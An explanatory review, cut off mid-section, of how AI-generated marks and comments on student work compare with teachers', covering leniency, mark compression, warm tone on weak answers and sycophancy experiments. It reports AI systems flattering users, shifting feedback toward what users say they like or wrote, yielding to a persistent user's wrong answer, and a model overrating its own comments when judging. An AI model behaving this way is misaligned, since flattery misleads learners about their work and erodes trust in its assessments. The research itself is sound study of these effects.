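# How inflated AI feedback affects learners and workers who depend on it

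## What inflated feedback is and how it is measured

Inflated feedback rates a piece of work, in marks or in words, more favourably than a defensible standard would. Teachers, managers and friends have always given some. It has become a question about artificial intelligence because people now ask chatbots how good their essays, code and draft papers are, and some schools and universities are trying out AI systems as markers. Nearly all of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply.

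Researchers need to find out whether AI feedback is systematically kinder than the work deserves, and how lenient feedback affects the recipient's skill, effort and self-assessment over time. They can measure leniency directly by comparing AI marks with human marks for the same work. Lasting harm is much harder to observe, and most of the evidence on it comes from related cases, such as lenient human teachers.

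### Feedback, marks and praise

*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) defines feedback as information about a person's performance or understanding, whether it comes from a teacher, a book or the learner looking up the answer. Hattie and Timperley say its purpose is to close the gap between current performance and a goal, so good feedback tells learners what the goal is, how they are doing and what to do next. A mark tells them only how they are doing, in a single number. Praise often tells them none of the three, and Hattie and Timperley argue that it does little to raise achievement because it contains so little information about the task.

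Inflation makes the gap look smaller than it is. Hattie and Timperley list several ways students get rid of a gap without learning anything, such as settling for work far below their capabilities. An inflated mark can have the same effect without the student deciding to settle.

Feedback can be too favourable in at least four ways. The marks can all be too high. They can be compressed, so that weak and strong work get similar marks. The tone of the comments can be warmer than the work warrants. The comments can also leave out faults, which can mislead even if every sentence is true. A marker can do any one of these without the others, so a single measure of "leniency" tends to miss some of them.

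### Two assessors with the same average

Suppose a teacher marks four essays 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. Assessor A adds 1.75 to each of the teacher's marks. Assessor B gives 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5.

| | Teacher | Assessor A | Assessor B | B minus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 2 | 3.75 | 6 | +4 |
| Essay 2 | 4 | 5.75 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Essay 3 | 6 | 7.75 | 7 | +1 |
| Essay 4 | 8 | 9.75 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
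| Average | 5 | 6.75 | 6.75 | +1.75 |

Mean bias is the average of the assessor's mark minus the reference mark, so a positive value means leniency. It is +1.75 for both A and B. Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, and its maximum is 1. Both assessors' marks have a correlation of exactly 1 with the teacher's, so neither statistic distinguishes A from B.

Anyone who knows about the 1.75 bias can subtract it from A's marks to recover the teacher's. Subtracting it from B's marks gives 4.25, 4.75, 5.25 and 5.75. The mean bias is now zero, but the weakest essay's mark is still 2.25 too high and the strongest's is 2.25 too low. Feedback can therefore have zero average bias and still be badly inflated for the weakest students.

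Each of B's marks is 5.5 plus a quarter of the teacher's mark, so in principle the teacher's marks could be recovered by reversing the formula. Real markers also make random errors, however. Because B shrinks every 2-point difference to half a point, an error of half a point is enough to make neighbouring essays tie, and stretching the marks fourfold would stretch the error fourfold too. Even without such errors, rounding to whole marks would give at least two of the four students the same result. The compression shows up in the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average, which is 2.24 for the teacher and for A but 0.56 for B. The student whose essay earned a 2 sees a 6 from B and can't calculate any of this.

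Real audits can also miss inflation if they measure only correlation with human marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 977 Brazilian school essays. Their correlations with the human marks were nearly equal, from .47 to .56, but the models' average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Compression need not come from carelessness. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, model a manager who wants to rate staff accurately, sees only a noisy sign of how good each one is, and feels worse about rating someone too low than too high. In their numerical example, competence averages 50 with an SD of 8, the noise has an SD of 6, and the manager minds underrating six times as much as overrating. The best guess about an employee pulls the observed performance towards the average, because part of any extreme performance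 is luck. The weight on the observation is 8² / (8² + 6²), or 0.64. The manager then adds 5.1 for safety:

rating = 50 + 0.64 × (observed performance − 50) + 5.1

An employee who seems to be at 60 gets 61.5, and one who seems to be at 40 gets 48.7. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 13, and the weakest employees get the most inflated ratings. The model concerns human managers and does not explain how LLMs arrive at their marks, but *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM evaluators also bunched their scores towards the middle of the scale.

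Claims of compression are probably too large when they rest on one human mark per essay. Suppose essays are sorted by that mark to check whether the AI is generous to the bottom group and harsh to the top one. Human marks contain error, so the bottom group will include some decent essays that were marked too harshly. Any second assessor, however fair, will on average mark that group higher, an effect called regression to the mean. Sunkavalli's remedy is to use two human marks per essay, one for sorting and the other for comparison. In four sets of English essays checked this way, compression remained in two, was absent in one and was reversed in the other.

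### Tone and missing faults

Inflation in comments has to be measured differently from inflation in marks. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared teachers' comments on 3,041 computer science answers with comments by three LLMs. They searched each comment for typical wording to decide whether it contained praise, pointed out missing content, flagged a misconception or suggested an improvement. To measure tone, they used a program that scores text from −1 to +1 by how negative or positive its words are. Most importantly, they then split the results by the teacher's grade, which shows whether comments become less warm as the work gets worse. One model had almost no mean bias in its marks but still wrote warmly about the worst answers. These methods are crude (a comment that patiently explains a misunderstanding without a word like "incorrect" may not count as flagging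 one), but they detect warmth towards poor work that marks alone would not show.

A warm tone misleads only a reader who takes it at face value. In *Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026), people graded short essays from 1 to 5 and then commented on one of them, either in confidence or to the essay's writer, who never saw the grade. Comments to the writer were kinder. Those on essays graded 2 were as positive as confidential comments on essays graded 3. The writers seem to have expected this. One who had predicted an average grade of 2 raised the prediction only to 2.3 after a friendly comment from an evaluator whose hidden grade was 3. Across the experiment, writers raised or lowered their predictions in line with grades they could not see.

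Readers can therefore correct for feedback that is inflated by a constant amount, much as one can subtract 1.75 from Assessor A's scores. They can learn little from a tone that is equally warm about everything, because it doesn't vary with the quality of the work. The readers in 2022 were also interpreting other people, which they had practiced all their lives, so the findings don't establish whether learners discount a chatbot's compliments equally well.

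Omitted faults are the hardest form of inflated feedback to count, because someone has to know which faults were there. One solution is to plant them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an LLM to write contradictions into research papers, then tested whether AI reviewers found them. Human raters checked 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% did not flow coherently from the surrounding sentences, which should make them easier to spot than genuine mistakes. A reviewer's miss rate on planted errors is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how often it misses genuine ones. People also miss many planted faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of them.

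### Too lenient compared with what?

Every measure so far except planted errors relies on human marks, which are themselves unreliable. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used an exam that 570 students sat and two people graded independently. The two graders' totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, ranging from 0.85 to 3.55 depending on the pair. Habibullah and colleagues use 2.61 as the yardstick for AI error, which seems right, though they note that it slightly favours the AI because they compare the AI with the average of two graders, and averaging cancels some of the human noise.

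Essays are harder to mark consistently. Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) report in *Marking the markers* that the six of them, all academics, marked 25 first-year bioscience essays with a shared rubric. They never all gave the same mark for a criterion, and their marks sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. One of them noticed that they often agreed on the comments but not on the mark. If that holds more widely, a list of faults is a more reliable standard than a mark.

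Unlike random disagreement, shared leniency doesn't average out over many pieces of work. McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues (2004), in *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects*, found that supervisors at Edinburgh's medical school marked their own students' reports higher than second markers did, by nearly half a step on a scale of A+, A, A− and so on. The two marks correlated at only 0.28. Most of the supervisors also second-marked other supervisors' students, so the same people were apparently more lenient with students they knew. *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam* reports similar leniency in practical exams, where medical schools' own examiners scored students higher than a shared outside examiner did on one part of the checklist, though not consistently on the other.

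If the teachers are lenient, a positive mean bias understates how inflated the AI's marks are, and a mean bias of zero shows only that the AI is as lenient as the teachers on average. A negative mean bias may even correct for the teachers' leniency.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) partly avoids the problem by counting how often an AI mark falls inside the range of the human marks, instead of treating the average human mark as correct. Using another AI to judge feedback is less promising. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an LLM rated AI-written feedback higher than human raters did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower.

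### Measuring what happens to the person

Calibration is the "degree of fit" between a person's estimate of their own performance and their actual performance (Bol and Hacker, 2012, *Calibration Research*). It matters here because self-assessment affects effort. *Exploring Performance Calibration in Relation to Better or Worse Than Average Effect* gives the usual reasoning that a student who wrongly believes things are going well may work less, and one who underestimates their own ability may avoid difficult tasks. Harsh feedback can therefore do harm too, by leading students to underestimate themselves.

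Calibration is easy to score on right-or-wrong questions. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) subtracts the number of answers a student got correct from the number the student judged correct, so someone who expects 8 and gets 5 scores +3, which is overconfidence. A student can score zero and still be wrong about which answers were correct, so the study also counts the questions on which judgement and result agreed. Essays have no answer key, so *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment*, by Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues, compares the student's own score with an expert's, which brings back the problem with human reference marks.

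To compare studies that use different tests, researchers report SD effects, which are differences divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation, or SD). The Dutch blog post *Meta-analyse* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis by León, Panadero and García-Martínez, which pooled 160 articles covering 29,352 people and found that students overestimate their work by 0.206 SD. On a test where marks have an SD of 15, that is about 3 marks. Dividing by the spread hides compression, because Assessor B's half-point steps and the teacher's 2-point steps come out identical in SD units. Outcomes scored by the lenient marker can't be used to measure harm.

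An unaided test, which people take later without AI help, is a better outcome measure than scores from AI-assisted practice. *Beyond Access* (2026), a paper on an undergraduate statistics course, explains that those scores may reflect the support available at the time rather than what the student has retained.

Skill and calibration need separate tests because one can improve without the other. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people with AI help scored about 3 points higher but overestimated their scores by about 4. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people who had misjudged their own performance cut their average self-assessment error from 1.67 to 1.14 after a tutorial, but their success at logic problems under misleading AI advice hardly changed.

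### What each kind of evidence can show

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviewed 70 studies of LLMs in education and separated risks in what the models produce from effects on learners. The same distinction applies to inflated feedback. Comparisons of AI with human assessors can show that the AI is lenient, to the extent that the human marks are reliable. Tests for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or avoid contradicting its user at the expense of accuracy, can also show leniency, but neither method can show that anyone learned less.

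Evidence about learners is less direct. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, can show how feedback and praise affect performance, but the classic ones predate LLMs and mostly compare feedback with no feedback, rather than accurate feedback with inflated feedback. Studies of lenient grading and of grade inflation (grades higher than students' measured achievement predicts) can follow students for years. But the graders in these studies are human teachers, and grades affect students' later opportunities in a way that a chatbot's comments do not.

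Experiments with deliberately agreeable AI come closest to isolating the effect of flattery because they assign it at random, but their short sessions can't show what a year of it would do. Trials in courses and workplaces run longer and use real tasks. However, an AI tutor in such a trial also explains, corrects and answers questions at any hour, so unless the researchers deliberately varied its leniency, the trial can't show whether inflated feedback did any harm.

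## How AI marks and comments on student work compare with teachers'

AI systems' average marks are sometimes higher than teachers' and sometimes lower, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. There is better evidence that AI is too generous to weak work than that it is lenient overall, and some evidence that its comments stay warm even when its marks are strict. These comparisons do not show whether inflated feedback harms learning.

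These studies mostly test AI as an examiner. A researcher tells the model to mark to a standard and gives it an anonymous answer, often with a marking scheme. Students who paste in a draft and ask whether it is any good give the model much less information, and what they say about themselves or the draft can change the reply. AI feedback may well be kinder in ordinary use than in these studies.

### Average marks

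Zhao and colleagues had three LLMs grade 3,041 answers that an instructor had graded from 0 to 10. The answers came from 79 students at a Spanish university and covered 50 open-ended questions on software development. The LLMs received only the question, the answer and the instructor's ideal answer. On average, DeepSeek-V3.2 graded 0.55 points lower than the instructor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.06 higher and Qwen-Flash 1.28 higher. Qwen's grades were therefore nearly two points higher than DeepSeek's on average, although all three models' grades correlated about equally well with the instructor's (0.79 to 0.82).

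Even within this one course, a model's bias changed with the topic. DeepSeek graded answers on software architecture 1.16 points too low, but graded answers on Spring Boot, a toolkit for building web services, 0.32 points too high. Qwen graded the Spring Boot answers 2.27 points too high.

A model can also switch from strict to lenient between two exams of the same kind. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Gemini 2 Flash marked ninth-grade essays 1.11 points below the human graders on a 27-point scale, and twelfth-grade essays 1.73 points above them. GPT-4.1 marked both sets above the human graders, by 1.71 and 4.68 points. A harsher marking prompt reduced its twelfth-grade gap only to 4.27 points.

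Tests of more capable models still give mixed results on whether AI marks too generously. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.68 marks too generous on a 20-mark scale when marking handwritten university exams, even with three rubric files to guide it. The same paper cites a study of 4,315 essays in which humans were generally more lenient than LLMs, and concludes that AI marking is not inherently biased in one direction. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from the universities of Cambridge and Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. All three models gave lower marks on average than the human markers at each university.

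The table converts these biases into percentages of each marking scale.

| Study | Work | AI mark minus human mark, % of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Short computer science answers | −5.5 (DeepSeek), +0.6 (Gemini), +12.8 (Qwen) |
| *Machine-Assisted Grading* | Ninth-grade essays | −13.6 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to +6.3 (GPT-4.1) |
| *Machine-Assisted Grading* | Twelfth-grade essays | +6.4 (Gemini 2 Flash), +17.3 (GPT-4.1) |
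| *Reliability of Claude Code* | Handwritten university exams | +3.4 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Corsi and colleagues | Psychology assignments | −4.2 to −0.8 (three models, three universities) |

Replacing a model with its successor can move the marks as well. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the marks shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A student who tracks progress with a chatbot over a year could mistake an update for improvement or decline. Trained human raters in the same audit differed from each other in average severity by about 1% of the scale, against 15 to 33% between the strictest and most lenient models on the same English essays. (With 11 models and only two humans per essay, some of that difference is to be expected.)

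The most favourable results for AI come from school exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the GCSE, the exams that pupils in most of the UK take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer independently. On English essays, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed little bias towards generous or harsh marking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two harshest models.

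Fox and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical marks, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In English, the best model's agreement with the examiners was 0.75, while the examiners' agreement with each other was 0.65. In maths the figures were 0.86 and 0.84, and in science 0.74 and 0.69. The comparison somewhat favours the models because it uses the best of several in each subject. Random error from both examiners also lowers their agreement with each other, whereas a model that gives the same answer the same mark every time adds much less. The English result is based on only eight questions, and all three researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the data. Still, a model that inflated every essay's mark would have struggled to reach 0.75, because kappa falls when marks are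 too high.

In the computer vision exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, averaging two graders' marks made AI look noticeably more accurate. On a 35-mark scale, marks from five open models differed by 1.75 to 2.01 from the graders' average, but by 2.2 to 2.5 from either grader alone. These small models were therefore about as good as another grader, but not better than both.

### Strict instructions and strict marking

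Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations, including ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, mark about 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions from a university exam. Under the "baseline" instructions, the models deducted too much for partly correct reasoning, which might suggest that AI is stricter than teachers by default. Sapkota and Murshed then added "liberal" instructions, which told the models to credit valid ideas even when the notation or presentation was poor.

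The liberal instructions brought every model closer to the human marks. Across the models, the average error in a student's total fell from 12.5–18.4 points to 8.0–13.8 points. The errors were large in both cases, since the human totals spanned only about 30 points.

But the baseline instructions were strict, because they required the models to look for explicit evidence and complete justification. The study also does not report the average signed difference between AI and human marks, so how much harsher the AI marks were is unknown. It does show that changing the instructions can make the same model markedly more or less generous. The more generous marks did not always rank students better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34 as its average error shrank, although with 28 students both correlations are imprecise.

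*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looks more closely at why AI can be too strict. The study compared o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants on 30 submissions to a five-part proof problem. The model often found a real mistake but judged it more serious than the teaching assistants did. It also penalised students for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and for proving a result differently from the instructor. On the last part, the two groups of teaching assistants chose the same rubric item 93% of the time, while the model agreed with either group only a third of the time.

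Some of this strictness is error, as when an AI deducts marks for a valid alternative proof. Low AI marks therefore don't guarantee accurate feedback, and a chatbot told to "be harsh" may only make different mistakes.

### Weak essays and strong essays

In the psychology study, the models' marks were slightly too low on average, but their errors were much larger at both ends of the scale. British universities mark out of 100, with 70 and above a First and 40 the usual pass mark. The models' marks were on average 1.7 points too low for essays that human markers had given 60 to 64, 11.6 points too high for those given less than 50, and 11.9 points too low for those given a First. An essay that earned 45 from a human would typically get a mark in the high 50s from the models, a full degree class better.

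Corsi and colleagues calculate that when teachers' marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the AI marks differed by only 2.5 to 3. This is close to the imaginary Assessor B, whose marks differed by a quarter as much as the teacher's.

Some of this would happen with any second marker, because of regression to the mean. If two human markers use the same spread of marks, a 10-point gap in the first marker's list will shrink in the second's, on average, to 10 times the correlation between them. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on psychology degrees that found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 for compulsory courses and lower ones for optional courses. For compulsory courses, a second human would therefore preserve roughly 5 to 9 points of the gap. The models preserved 3 at most, so they seem to compress marks more than people do, but the full 11.6 points can't be attributed to AI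 generosity. Each assignment had only one official mark, so there is no second human mark to help separate the two effects.

This pattern is common but not universal. Corsi and colleagues cite another study of psychology essays, by Wetzler and colleagues, in which AI was also more lenient than instructors on weaker work and harsher on stronger work. But Sunkavalli found this pattern in only two of four sets of school essays, in a check that used two human marks per essay.

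Asking a second chatbot would not have helped these students much. The three models came from different companies, but all three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. A student who got the same encouraging mark from all three might reasonably take it as confirmation, but would often be wrong. Asking the same chatbot again would have helped even less, because the marks barely changed when the researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times.

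Simple fixes did little to make the models' marks more accurate. Giving the models the university's full marking rubric improved none of them and made Gemini worse. Explicitly telling them not to bunch marks in the middle also improved none and made Claude less accurate. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 points by correcting its general strictness. When its marks were also stretched to match the spread of the human marks, the error rose to 7.58 points, because stretching enlarged Claude's mistakes along with the real differences.

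The models may also reward polished writing more than human markers do. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. Human marks were reliably associated with 5 of them and the three models' combined marks with 20. Part of this difference arises because, as the researchers acknowledge, averaging three models removes some random variation, which makes associations easier to detect than in a single human mark. The contrast also varied by university, with the AI marks having the stronger association for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan but only 14 at Nottingham. If the tendency is real, students could raise an AI mark by polishing their prose, which chatbots will readily do for them, without improving the argument.

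How often the models got the degree class right varied widely by university. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a news item from May 2026, gives figures of 63% for Cambridge, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan. It reports that the researchers suspected the range of grades was responsible, since a model that pulls marks toward the middle can more easily match marks already bunched there. The full paper, published in October, shows that this explains little of the widest gap. The average error was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and the mix of grades accounted for only 0.4 of those points. The rest came from less accurate marking of work within the same grade band, for reasons the study could not identify. Good results in a trial at one university may therefore not carry over to another.

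### Praise and missed misunderstandings

Zhao and colleagues also compared the comments and found the largest differences on the worst answers, which the instructor had graded 0 to 2.

| Comments on answers graded 0 to 2 | Instructor | Three LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Contain praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Flag a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Average tone, from −1 to +1 | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |

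All three models wrote warmer comments on these answers than the instructor did, including DeepSeek, which marked more strictly. Across all grades, DeepSeek included praise in 83.5% of its comments and the instructor in 63.7%. In this dataset, the models inflated tone more consistently than marks. Someone who chose DeepSeek for its strict marking would still have passed on a lot of praise for poor work.

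The models' tone varied somewhat with the quality of the answer, so Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate when they describe it as uniformly positive. It averaged 0.37 to 0.40 over all answers, clearly higher than for the worst answers, and the models praised weak work less often than good work. The instructor's tone varied much more, from −0.07 for the worst answers to +0.45 for the best. The models' tone was compressed into a narrower range, like the marks in the psychology study. A student who had read many of these AI comments might learn that slightly cooler praise meant weak work, but a student who reads one or two is unlikely to notice.

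The misconception figures need more caution, because the keyword search can miss a correction phrased as advice. "You should distinguish a unit test from an integration test" could count only as a suggestion. The models made suggestions about 20 times as often as the instructor did on the worst answers, so phrasing may explain some of the apparent gap in diagnosis. "Correctly" was one of the markers of praise, and a simple search would also find it in "you have not correctly explained". Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of comments by hand but give no error rate.

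The tone score has a similar weakness. Words like "error" and "fail" sound negative but are ordinary technical terms in a software testing course. The exam was also in Spanish and the example phrases are in English, so the analysis probably relied on translations.

The instructor's comments were also longer, averaging 59 words against the models' 23 to 28, which left more room to explain what a student had misunderstood. AI feedback is not typically that short. The University of Cambridge reports that when the Cambridge-led team asked its models for feedback, they wrote three to eight times as much as the original markers. The three models in the computer science study were low-cost, and the data cover a single institution. A more capable model allowed to write longer comments might diagnose much more.

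The same study found that the models' separate scores for accuracy, reasoning and terminology rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. A student who sees three similar scores may think the work has passed three separate checks, when the model has in effect repeated one overall impression. Human markers do this too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in LLMs than in trained human raters. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the effect.

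Praise related differently to performance in a statistics course in Munich. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on 70 students' answers in a mock exam. Of the 276 they coded in detail, 68% contained personal praise such as "Well done!" Like a sensible teacher, GPT-4 gave this praise far more often to students with full marks than to students with none, who received more explanation of the underlying concepts instead.

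It is also weak evidence about AI's natural tone, because the exam platform gave GPT-4 a standing instruction to "consistently use positive, motivating language". There were no teacher comments for comparison either. Many products contain similar instructions that students never see, so some of the warmth in the feedback will come from choices made by the company that built the tool.

In the Munich study, about 7% of GPT-4's comments contained an error, even though it had the correct solutions. The rate was 11% for wrong answers and under 3% for right ones, so the students who most needed reliable feedback were the least likely to get it. Some errors were too strict rather than too lenient, as when GPT-4 rejected some correct answers of 0.3021 euros because the model solution gave the amount as 30 cents. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents still rated the feedback as useful.

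### Whether AI overlooks faults

In other comparisons, AI does not avoid pointing out faults. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared comments on school essays by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four open models with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. The models' comments were more critical by one measure, with direct corrections in 56% of them, compared with 25% of the teachers'.

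However, about 73% of the models' comments called for mechanical fixes that needed no new thinking, such as spelling corrections, compared with 48% of the teachers' comments. The models' comments less often prompted students to interpret their evidence, connect ideas across the essay or judge whether a passage worked. A student could make all the mechanical fixes and still have a weak argument. The task may have encouraged such comments, since the models had to attach each one to a specific excerpt, which suits spelling mistakes better than problems with the whole essay.

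In the proof-based course, Mahinpei and colleagues found the model's diagnoses useful as well as strict. They asked 13 further teaching assistants to rank anonymous comments by the model, a graduate assistant and an undergraduate assistant, along with the option of writing a new comment. In the 81 rankings where all four options were available, the model's comment came first 28 times and the graduate assistant's 25 times. The teaching assistants valued the model's thoroughness on work with major errors. On correct proofs, they complained that it was wordy and too demanding, asking for explanations nobody needed.

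Older models could be overcritical too. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes a test by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 checked students' programs for three kinds of fault. The models caught most of the real faults but often reported others that did not exist. The paper also cites a comparison by Steiss and colleagues on 200 school essays, in which trained teachers scored somewhat higher than GPT-3.5 even for supportive tone.

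The evidence that AI takes a warm tone towards weak work is more consistent than the evidence that it marks leniently, but it comes mainly from one course and three cheap models. The evidence that AI fails to diagnose students' problems is less consistent than either. AI readily finds surface faults and those that a model solution exposes. It seems more likely to miss the misunderstanding behind a poor answer, but the studies have barely measured this with strong models.

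### Why an LLM is a poor judge of feedback

Having human experts rate feedback is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask another LLM to do it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* shows how this can distort a comparison. Nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model wrote comments on students' explanations of short pieces of code. Three researchers rated the comments out of 10 without knowing who had written them, and o1 then rated them with the same rubric.

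The human raters gave o1's comments an average of 8.5, compared with an overall mean of 7.9 for the assistants, whose individual averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6. When o1 did the rating, it scored its own comments higher and the assistants' lower than the human raters had, which exaggerated its advantage. It overrated its own comments on several criteria, including whether they identified a flaw in the student's answer.

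That criterion matters most for inflated feedback, and o1 was least reliable on it. The human raters agreed moderately with each other (weighted kappas of 0.44 to 0.46), but o1 agreed less with them (0.14 to 0.28).

Because the same model wrote and rated the comments, the experiment can't separate a preference for its own work from a preference for AI-style writing in general. Another, simpler explanation is that if a model overlooks a misconception when writing a comment, it will probably overlook it again when rating that comment, and so won't lower its rating for the omission. Using a model from another company as the judge may not solve this. In the psychology study, the errors of models from three companies correlated at 0.74 to 0.78, even after Corsi and colleagues allowed for the human mark.

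The risk is smaller when an LLM only sorts comments into types and people check the results. Tan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label comments as types such as corrections, praise and questions, and its labels matched human ones in 92% of a sample of 100. But before counting, they used LLMs to help discard inaccurate or irrelevant comments. Their figures therefore describe acceptable AI comments and leave out some of the bad advice that students would have received.

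## Whether AI feedback changes with what the learner says or who the learner is

AI often gives warmer feedback on the same piece of work when the user says they like it or wrote it, and cooler feedback when they say they dislike it. The feedback can also change when the request mentions the student's race, motivation or school record. These findings are about how lenient the feedback is, not how that leniency affects learning.

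The comparisons with teachers mostly used anonymous work. To find out how a student's remarks affect feedback, researchers ask for feedback on the same text twice and change only one thing in the request, for example by adding "I wrote this". Because the text is identical, its quality can't explain a consistent difference in the feedback. The test also doesn't rely on human marks, which can be unreliable. LLMs vary their replies even when the request stays the same, so researchers need hundreds of pairs to tell whether the change had an effect.

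The test can't show which of the two replies is more accurate. A chatbot that praised everything lavishly would pass, because its feedback wouldn't change with what the user said.

### Liking the work or having written it

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They made each request first in neutral terms and then with an added remark such as "I really like the argument". GPT-4 judged which comment was more positive. The chatbots tended to comment more warmly when the user said they liked or had written the text, and more coolly when the user said they disliked it.

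Agreeing with the user can also make feedback too harsh. One of the arguments was that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours, which is broadly correct. A user who liked the argument was told by Claude 2 that it was a strong scientific argument, while a user who disliked it was told that it had a "flawed premise" and, wrongly, that sunlight does not contain all the visible colours.

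Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They ran it without special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy above agreement, and with instructions to flatter the user. GPT-4o compared each reply with the model's reply to a neutral request in the same condition. It made each comparison twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges can favour a reply for its position. The table gives the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, in which the remark made the feedback more positive.

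| Remark added | No special instructions | Told to be objective | Told to flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7 | 65.2 | 90.4 |
| "I wrote" | 79.5 | 64.4 | 80.8 |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| "I did not write" | 45.6 | 48.0 | 37.6 |

A figure of 50% would mean the remark had no consistent effect, since the feedback became warmer as often as cooler. The 94.7% after "I really like" is close to the maximum. "I wrote" had a weaker effect, but students are more likely to say or imply it, if only by asking about "my essay".

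These percentages show how often the feedback became warmer, but not by how much, so one kinder adjective counts the same as a glowing review. Leaving out ties also makes the effect look more common than it is. For example, if GPT-4o had rated 40% of pairs as ties, 94.7% of the rest would be only 57% of all pairs.

A student who praises a draft will probably get warmer feedback than one who criticises the same draft. Both replies lean towards what the student already thinks, so neither is much use for checking that opinion. If this also happens in ordinary use, students could become worse at judging their own work, because overconfident students would hear too little criticism and underconfident students too much.

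Telling the model to be objective greatly weakened the effect of "I really like" but hardly changed the effect of "I really dislike", which still made the feedback less positive in 93% of the pairs that differed. This may be because the instructions to skip unnecessary praise and point out flaws discourage flattery but not joining in with a user's criticism.

These remarks changed the replies of the version told to flatter about as much as they changed those of the version with no special instructions. That doesn't prove that the two versions flatter equally, because each version's replies were compared only with its own neutral replies, and those of the flattering version may already be full of praise.

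Naveed and Fain, who also ran experiments with people, gave the same versions of the model other tests of sycophancy. On questions with two possible answers, the ordinary model agreed with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. It was also given 1,591 personal disputes, each told once from each side. In 25% of them, it sided with each person when that person told the story.

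The instructions mattered much more when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The model's final accuracy was 82% when it was told to be objective, 60% without instructions and 9% when it was told to flatter. All versions scored 53 to 54% on a separate set of questions without any pressure, so the instructions had not changed the model's underlying ability to answer correctly. A chatbot's resistance to pressure over facts is therefore a poor predictor of how it will assess a user's essay.

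### Suggesting an answer

Students checking homework often ask "Is it C?" instead of an open question. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested how such hints affect the accuracy of five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set covering 57 subjects. The models answered each question with no hint, with "Is it...?" followed by a right or wrong option, and with "I'm thinking it's either... or..." followed by one right and one wrong option or two wrong ones.

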